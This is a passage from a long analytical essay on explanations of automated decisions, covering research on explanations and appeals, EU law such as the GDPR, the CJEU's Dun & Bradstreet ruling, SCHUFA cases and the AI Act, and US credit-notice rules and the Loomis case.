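An explanation could make people more likely to challenge a decision, by showing them what to dispute, or less likely, by making it seem reasonable. The experiments so far mostly point to the second effect. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had used AI in reaching a decision against them. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation. On seven-point scales:

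- Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one.
- Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60.
- The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation.

Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint, so people had not become content with the ruling. The fall in that intention might be a good thing if explanations discouraged hopeless appeals, but the reported figures do not separate sound rulings from mistaken ones. An explanation that reduced appeals against both equally would leave some people with mistaken rulings worse off.

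In the study, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanation and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal a court's respect for people's need to understand. That respect is valuable in itself, but the finding is somewhat concerning because a court can convey respect without telling someone anything that would help her find a mistake. An agency that wanted fewer appeals could use the study to write its letters, whether or not its decisions improved.

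Job applicants react similarly. *Rejected by an AI?* compared reactions to rejection letters from an AI and from a person, with and without an explanation. For rejections by AI, the average rating for the fairness of the process was 1.70 without an explanation and 2.10 with one. For rejections by a person, it was 2.12 without an explanation, about the same as for an explained rejection by AI, and 2.32 with one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges narrowed when the AI's decisions were more interpretable, and also when people got a hearing. A hearing at least lets the person present her own evidence, which a letter explaining the decision does not.

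Feeling fairly treated is different from being able to spot a mistake. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues on people who worked with an AI system. Those who read a fluent explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right caught 37.5%. The first version of the paper presented this as a "persuasion paradox", but an August 2026 revision dropped that title and reported that the differences between the four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The result is suggestive at most, and the participants were checking someone else's answers, not contesting decisions about themselves.

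Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had no stake in the decision. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process had affected the people whose cases went through it. A more informative experiment would give people both correct and incorrect decisions, vary what they receive (a counterfactual, their recorded data, or the chance to ask a few questions), and count how many of the incorrect decisions they overturn. A good explanation would lead people to appeal more of the incorrect decisions and fewer of the correct ones.

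## What European law requires an explanation to contain

A person who wants to contest a decision needs information that the decision-maker may prefer to withhold. European Union law entitles her to some of it, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and since 20 November 2026 also under new rules on consumer credit. Judges now accept that she has a right to an explanation, but how much it must contain is still disputed. In particular, there is disagreement over whether a lender must tell her only how it reached the decision or must also show that it had good grounds.

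### Was there ever a right to explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

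Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, whether they collect the data from the person or obtain it elsewhere.

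None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. It appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, as one of the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not legally binding. Górski reports that scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

The wording supported both sides. Legislators had put the explanation in the preamble and left it out of Article 22's list of safeguards, which looks deliberate. Companies also have to describe the "logic involved" when they collect someone's data, before they have made a decision, so the phrase might mean only a general description of the system. On the other hand, people can make an Article 15 request after the decision, and the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made.

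Judges were divided too. An Amsterdam appeal court ruled in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the weights its system uses across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), argued that people should receive both those general weights and the reasons for their own result.

### When a score counts as a decision

Another weakness of Article 22, well known to people with poor credit scores, was that the bank and the credit bureau could each direct complaints to the other. The lawyer Beata Hubrig describes this in a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026). When a rejected customer complained, the bank sent them to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

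In December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The bureau then has to answer for the score under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though another company sends the rejection letter.

The test still excludes many cases from the law. If a loan officer gives the score only modest weight among several considerations, calculating it may not count as a decision. And a rejected customer can rarely see how the bank used her score, so she may be unable to prove that the score was decisive.

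### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile operator denied a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her finances as too weak.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna,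 which was responsible for enforcement, then refused to act because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation.

So CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court now had to determine exactly what the company should hand over, and it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
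- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as might happen if everyone aged 30 to 39 got the same number of points

According to the expert, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The information CK received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal indicated that she might be unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna judges saw clear signs that the company had given her false information, and they asked the CJEU whether she had a right to find out if it had. They warned that otherwise any company could give false information and the right of access would be useless.

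### The ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU settled the old dispute by finding in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. The court reasoned that people need this information mainly to express their point of view and contest the decision, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

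The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get a specific result, such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complicated calculation doesn't excuse the company from giving this explanation.

The judges also ruled that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

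According to the CJEU, if Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the profile that the operator relied on, she could demand it. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her. The opening words of Article 15(1) already gave her a separate right to check whether her data were correct.

The Vienna court asked whether an explanation must contain enough for its recipient to verify it herself. The CJEU did not impose that requirement. But a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep its rule that people generally have no right of access where access would compromise a trade secret.

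A judge may therefore see the formula and the comparison scores even if CK does not. The judge then acts as a forum in Bovens's sense, so CK does not need the skill to check the formula herself. But a dishonest company might avoid the procedure by claiming no secret and misdescribing its model. The authority would then have to become suspicious and use its own power under the GDPR to demand all the information it needs. CK's experience is not encouraging, since more than five years passed between an Austrian court first telling the company to explain itself and the CJEU's ruling.

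### Less than the formula, and more

The ruling requires a causal account, but not a complete one. The invented lender from earlier sections could print its whole formula on the refusal letter and still fail to comply, because most applicants could not understand the formula. A letter like this might comply: "We used your income, your debts and the time you have lived at your address. We would have approved you with a monthly income of about €3,860, a debt ratio of about 0.057, or about 7.9 years at your address, if nothing else had changed." Most people would learn more from this letter than from the formula, even though it contains far less information.

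The words "actually applied" set the most demanding requirement. An explanation from a stand-in model or a language model may fail it, because the explanation may not describe what produced the refusal. The CJEU did not specify how closely an explanation has to match the model, so it has not banned opaque models. But a lender that can't tell whether its explanations are faithful would struggle to show that it complies.

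The lender need not also justify its rule. The CJEU's references to "principles" and "reasons" might suggest otherwise, but in context they describe how a company used someone's data to arrive at a result. The lender could tell the applicant that recent moves lower her score without producing any evidence that they should. The judges did say that the right of access must let people check whether an organisation is processing their data lawfully. So the explanation has to give the applicant information she can use to make a legal objection, but the lender need not answer that objection in advance.

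The ruling's example is in some tension with its purpose, since counterfactuals help people apply again more than they help them show that a refusal was wrong. A lender could also mention only income and leave out the penalty for moving. The applicant could then object that, under the ruling, she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

### Germany's court turns to SCHUFA

German judges soon had to decide what these requirements meant for SCHUFA. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, Pfitzer (2026) describes one claimant, who received a letter from the bureau in October 2023. It gave him a "base score" of 20.22% and a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him over the past year. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in inquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

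A regional court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. The higher court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its criteria. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that order in his case and three others, and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

SCHUFA won its appeals, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court rejected several of the credit bureau's arguments in its written reasons. If a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The types include past defaults, recent credit applications, the length of a person's credit history and, in some circumstances,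 address data. SCHUFA cannot refuse by making a general claim that the explanation would reveal its algorithm. The claimants must rewrite two requests that the court found too vague.

The judges describe something closer to a feature attribution for groups of inputs than to the CJEU's example of varying the data. That makes sense for a credit bureau. SCHUFA knows its own weights, but the bank sets the minimum score for a loan, so SCHUFA may not know what would have changed the bank's decision.

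The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, judges may presume that the score caused it. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Claimants no longer need evidence from inside the bank. According to Rijo, the court named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from claimants.

Hubrig objects that people get the detailed explanation only after something has gone wrong. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA calculates her score has no right to the weights until she has lost a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, the judges have reduced a right of self-determination to a means of limiting damage. The court even doubted whether the GDPR's right to explanation covers the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

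The wording of the GDPR gives the court some support, because Article 15(1)(h) is about automated decisions, and a score that nobody has relied on is hard to call a decision. But the article requires information "at least in those cases", which allows for a duty in other cases too. Hubrig's objection is also strongest where explanations are most clearly useful, which is in helping people plan. A tenant who expects to move next year would like to know now how the move will affect her score. She could find out from the points SCHUFA now publishes, but SCHUFA publishes them by choice, and the four cases concern its older method.

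### Forbidden however well explained

Some decisions break the law no matter how well a company explains them. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while locked out.

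The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. A human rights group took the complaints to the French authority, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers less about those decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

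The Article 13 finding concerns what Uber should have told drivers without being asked. The Article 22 finding is more fundamental, because even a clear and accurate letter about a driver's reviews would not have put a person in charge of the decision.

### New duties for lenders

Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles the refused applicant to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment of her creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its "significance and effects on the decision". She can also express her point of view and ask the lender to review its assessment and decision. A directive obliges governments to pass national laws, so the details can vary between countries.

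Górski points out that the threshold is much lower than in the GDPR. The lender's assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. An applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even if the loan officer looked at a score and then made up his own mind, and she does not have to prove that he drew strongly on the score. The duty also falls on the lender, so the applicant has one company to ask. But if the lender bought the score from a bureau that keeps its weights secret, it may have trouble explaining the most important part of the assessment.

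The directive also sets a standard she can cite. Under Article 18(3), lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. The lender in this invented example would have to argue that the number of years at an address meets this description. Its figures might show that people who move default more often, but the applicant could reply that where she lives is not a financial circumstance.

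Germany tied a new rule on scoring to its law implementing the directive. The rule has also been in force since 20 November 2026. A draft from early that year would have banned the use of address data without exception. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but criticised the ban in particular. Such a ban can help people who have moved more than any explanation can, because it removes the factor they would otherwise have to contest. It might also cover how long someone has lived at an address, depending on how courts interpret "address data".

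### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers a wider range of decisions. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

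Article 86 of the AI Act could help someone whom the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions leave out. If a recruiter reads an automated ranking of candidates and then rejects one himself, the decision is not solely automated, but Article 86 can still apply. Because it refers to the decision and not only to the system's output, the candidate has a good argument that the employer's explanation must include the recruiter's own reasons.

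Article 86 may add little for credit decisions, because it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it entirely. But the words "only to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still covers anything the directive leaves out.

The starting date of the right to an explanation is debatable. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a separate chapter from those duties, so postponing them does not by itself postpone the right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and a company asked for an explanation before December 2027 may well argue that nobody can use the right until the rules defining such systems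 apply.

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. This proposal was separate from the one that amended the AI Act, so the July 2026 amendment did not change Article 22.

| Source of the duty | Who explains | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
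| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation responsible for the data | The person, without being asked | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Solely automated decisions with serious effects |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same, including a bureau whose score others draw strongly on | The person, on request | "the procedure and principles actually applied" | The same decisions |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An organisation that claims secrecy or the privacy of others | The data protection authority or a court | The information it says it must protect | A dispute over access under Article 15 |
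| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | The logic and risks of the processing, and its "significance and effects on the decision" | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected, on request | The system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" | Decisions based on Annex III systems, where no other EU law gives the same right |

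### Does the explanation have to include a legal justification?

Górski argues that these rights work only if the explanation includes a legal justification. Consumers have to be able to understand the decision and protect their interests, and raw output from an explanation method does not help them do either. The Consumer Credit Directive lets the applicant express her point of view, but to argue with a lender she needs to know its arguments, and a list of weights contains none. If the law accepts such a list, he writes, companies comply on paper without any benefit to consumers, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

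He compares the lender to a Polish judge who consults an expert. The judge nearly always follows the expert's opinion but has to give her own reasons in the judgment, not merely write that an expert has decided. A bank that relies on a credit bureau should likewise have to explain why the score supports a refusal under the law and the contract.

Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses support the same conclusion. Under them, organisations should explain which categories of data they use and *why these are pertinent*, how they build a profile, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. Explaining why the data and the profile are relevant means giving grounds for using them. Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision. The CJEU drew on the guidelines in CK's case for their advice to keep explanations simple,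 but it did not repeat the parts about relevance.

Górski also relies on the directive's wording, which requires an explanation to cover the "significance and effects" of the processing as well as its logic. This argument is weaker because the phrase refers to the effects of automated processing on the decision, so a lender could comply by saying how much the score counted.

One argument for a narrower reading is that none of the texts mentions justification. Legislators can require an organisation to show that its conduct was lawful, but here they asked for logic, procedure, principles and main elements. Other rules, such as Article 18(3) of the directive and the laws against discrimination, already govern whether the lender may use a factor. On this view, the lender only has to tell the applicant which factor it used. She can then challenge the use of that factor under those rules, and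 the lender will have to defend itself. Courts in several countries have also taken companies' economic interests into account and held that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores.

A justification also has to match the decision. CK was given a respectable account of equal weighting, but it did not match the profile behind her refusal. Adding the relevant provisions and a chain of legal argument would have made the account more impressive without making it true. Górski would leave the model's exact inner workings out of the explanation and concentrate on the procedure around the model. That is sensible for a letter to a consumer, but somebody still has to check that the reasons in the letter were the ones that led to the decision.

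He also moves too quickly from "actionable" to "legal". The applicant could act on a statement that a debt ratio of 0.057 would have got her the loan, even though it contains no legal argument. But she couldn't use it to dispute the penalty for moving. His conclusion is therefore more convincing for contesting a decision than for getting a better one next time. The CJEU put contesting first, so a court that wanted to adopt his reading could start there, though the judges have not yet done so. A workable compromise would be to require the lender to give the true main factors in the first letter, and its grounds for using them as soon as the applicant objects.

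### How well existing methods fit

Companies have to meet these duties with existing tools, and researchers have only begun to study whether those tools suit the law. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues* that little was known about what legal experts expect from explanation methods, and they questioned experts and practitioners about this with the GDPR in mind. Górski reports that in his research, lawyers who saw texts with the decisive passages highlighted were unsure what to make of the highlighting. Tax lawyers found the output of such methods completely unlike the arguments they normally work with.

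In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. A lawyer on the team translated each duty in the Act into properties that an explanation should have. Under Article 86, an explanation should name every factor that influenced the result and no others, but it does not have to cover the model's whole rationale. It should be short, and similar cases should get similar explanations. It should also be hard to manipulate, though this is only a partial requirement.

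The researchers then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. They got first estimates from ChatGPT, checked them against the literature and ended up changing every one. To score a method, they divide its ratings by five, average them within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and simplicity), and average the three results. The partial requirement counts half. Their ratings give these scores for Article 86:

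| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2. They did not vary their own ratings in the same way, although the ratings matter more than the weights. They gave SHAP the maximum score for naming the factors that influenced a result, even though its output depends on the baseline and is subject to the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

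The counterfactual method loses points mainly on stability, because its search can return different answers each time it runs. Each answer may still be true, and the CJEU has named this type of information as one that a court could accept. A ranking that puts SHAP first is therefore a poor guide to which explanation would satisfy a judge under the GDPR, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance even with the AI Act. They have not yet tested the scores on systems in real use, and they did not rate whether someone reading the explanation can find a mistake in the decision.

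## American refusal notices and the reasons public bodies owe

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination, in 1976, partly to educate consumers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a Senate report that listed things a refused applicant might usefully learn, starting with "their short residence in the area". So legislators were already thinking about a penalty for moving, like the invented lender's, fifty years ago. They wanted lenders to tell people about it, but did not ask whether it was a fair reason to refuse a loan.

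### What the notice contains

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or say that her score was too low.

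Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of these rules by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The number of reasons is not fixed, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. A credit bureau's list of what lowered someone's credit score is not enough, because the lender has to explain its own decision.

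A lender need not explain in a refusal notice how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant could easily guess that the period was too short, but Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone with six years who reads only "length of employment" would probably think, wrongly, that they had not been in the job long enough.

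### Two approved methods, two different letters

Lenders can choose how to derive the reasons from a score. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the minimum. For a model that adds up points, both methods are feature attributions with different baselines.

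The choice of method can change what the invented lender tells its refused applicant. Suppose that people who barely pass resemble the barely successful borrower in the earlier SHAP example, who had also spent one year at her address. Compared with them, the applicant loses no points for moving, but compared with all applicants she loses more for it than for anything else. If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, comparing her with all applicants produces a letter about her length of residence and her income, while comparing her with people who barely pass produces a letter about her debts and her income. Both letters explain the same refusal, but only the first mentions the penalty for moving, the factor she is most likely to dispute. The ban on omitting a principal reason does not help, because the method determines which reasons are principal. The CFPB also accepts any other method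 with results "substantially similar" to those of either method, although the two methods' results are not similar to each other here.

Neither letter tells her how to get the loan. If she cut her debt ratio to 0.20, the average for people who barely passed, her estimated probability of repayment would rise to 0.75, but the lender would still refuse her. Barocas and colleagues point out that, unlike a counterfactual explanation, neither method measures the distance to the threshold. They think principal reasons are meant to show people what counted most against them, while counterfactuals are meant to show what to change.

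For this reason, Barocas and colleagues say that principal reasons operate more like a justification. That is true only in the sense that they are the lender's stated grounds. A letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason contains no argument that this is a good ground for refusing anyone.

### How much the lender gets to choose

Barocas and colleagues argue more broadly that any explanation that highlights a few factors gives the lender a new kind of power, because the applicant can't see the ones the lender left out. If the lender advises her to earn more and borrow less, she might take a better-paid job without knowing that length of employment also counts, and be refused again.

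Loans can also be approved at different interest rates, and the changes that would get her an expensive loan may differ from those that would get her a cheap one. A lender could describe only the changes that are most profitable for it, and she might not realise there were others.

The lender's choice of scale also affects the advice. To find the smallest change, a program has to put factors such as income and years in a job on a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Barocas and colleagues extend this objection to principal reasons, but it is weaker there because the two approved methods compare points, which already have a common unit.

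Neither exchange rate reflects how burdensome a change would be for a particular person. A lender could give her better advice if it knew about her health, her family and her plans, but then it would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

At a minimum, they want the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. This would take little effort, and an adviser who knew the baseline could warn the applicant that a different baseline would produce a different list. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges a lawyer to act in a client's interests. This might work for advice about her next application. It seems less likely to work for a complaint about the last one, because the lender would have to help her build a case against itself.

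### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB has issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders not to settle for the closest reason listed on the sample form. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender considers her profession a guide to her future income. If it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

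CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. The circulars were policy statements that created no legal requirements, so the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for opaque models. States, other federal agencies and refused applicants can still bring cases. But lenders no longer have the federal regulator's warning about which reasons are too vague, and a court would have to decide that for itself.

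### Which laws ask whether a reason is good

A footnote in the 2023 circular pointed out that a lender could describe a factor accurately and still break the law by using it. The ECOA's ban on discrimination, rather than the duty to give reasons, governs whether a lender may use a factor. The ban forbids lenders to treat applicants worse on grounds such as race, sex, national origin or receipt of public assistance.

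A penalty for moving does not mention any protected group, so the applicant would need a different argument. Until July 2026, Regulation B provided one in its "effects test", which dated from 1977. If a lender's rule disproportionately excluded a protected group, the rule had to meet a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory rule could not meet as well. If the penalty mostly affected people born abroad, the lender could have shown that recent movers default more often, and the applicant could have replied that another formula predicts repayment equally well without using years at an address. This test was the closest that American credit law came to requiring lenders to justify their use of a factor.

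The CFPB removed the test with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, and now holds that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that this contradicts fifty years of congressional, judicial and regulatory authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

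They may soon have to decide. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), bringing the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

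The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still offers some protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. States can also make their own rules, though these face challenges too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the lenders' argument that the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. For now, a refused borrower is still entitled to learn which factor counted against her, but federal regulators are less likely to examine whether the lender should have used that factor.

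### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado's law on automated decisions has moved in the same direction. The state's 2024 act would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Its 2026 replacement is mainly about notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as those in California's privacy regulations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

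| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose output is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement |
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses that meet a threshold for revenue or for their use of personal data |
| Information for the person | After an adverse decision, a plain description of the decision and the system's role | On request, how the system processed her data, what it produced and how the business used the result |
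| Human involvement | Review on request, where commercially reasonable | An alternative process or a human appeal, with some exceptions |

California's rules cover fewer systems but require more detail about each decision. A business can avoid the rules by having someone review the output along with other information, as long as that person understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. The rules will also do little for many refused borrowers, because the state privacy law they are based on exempts personal information that banks collect under federal financial privacy law.

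In Colorado, an organisation has 30 days to send the description. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. She has to request the data themselves through another process, so the duty is narrower than the one Crosman (2026) describes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, which is to show customers all the data behind a refusal. She can have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions.

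The act also requires that a human reviewer be able to learn "the principal factors used to generate the output", but it does not list them among the things the affected person must receive. A refused borrower will get them anyway in her ECOA letter, which can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything the state requires. A rejected tenant or job applicant may not get such a letter, so she could learn that software affected the decision without learning what counted against her.

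The attorney general could fill this gap in the detailed rules, which are due by January 1. An interim draft came out on October 6. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve more months to comply. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Individuals cannot sue under the act, so its force will depend on how the attorney general chooses to enforce it.

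### Reasons that a court can review

Courts usually require more of public bodies than of lenders. An official needs legal authority and supporting evidence for a decision, and must often give reasons so that a judge can check both. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments.

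American courts also restrict when an agency may produce its reasons. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges assess an agency's decision by the reasons it relied on at the time, and its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with new ones. An agency that asked a language model to write reasons for a decision it had already made would risk breaking this rule. Judges seldom investigate whether stated reasons were sincere, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. Babic and colleagues treat a bribed judge as an extreme exception to the rule that only stated reasons matter, but the census case suggests that the exception is somewhat wider.

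### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Two American courts considered secret scores within a year of each other and reached different conclusions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because their developer kept its method secret.

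The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the scores had not determined his sentence. Under the ruling, judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

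Both parts of the reasoning have a weakness. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, checked his answers and found a mistake, but he could not prove how it had affected his score. The finding that the scores had made no difference relied on the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Shirley Abrahamson, a member of the Wisconsin court, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

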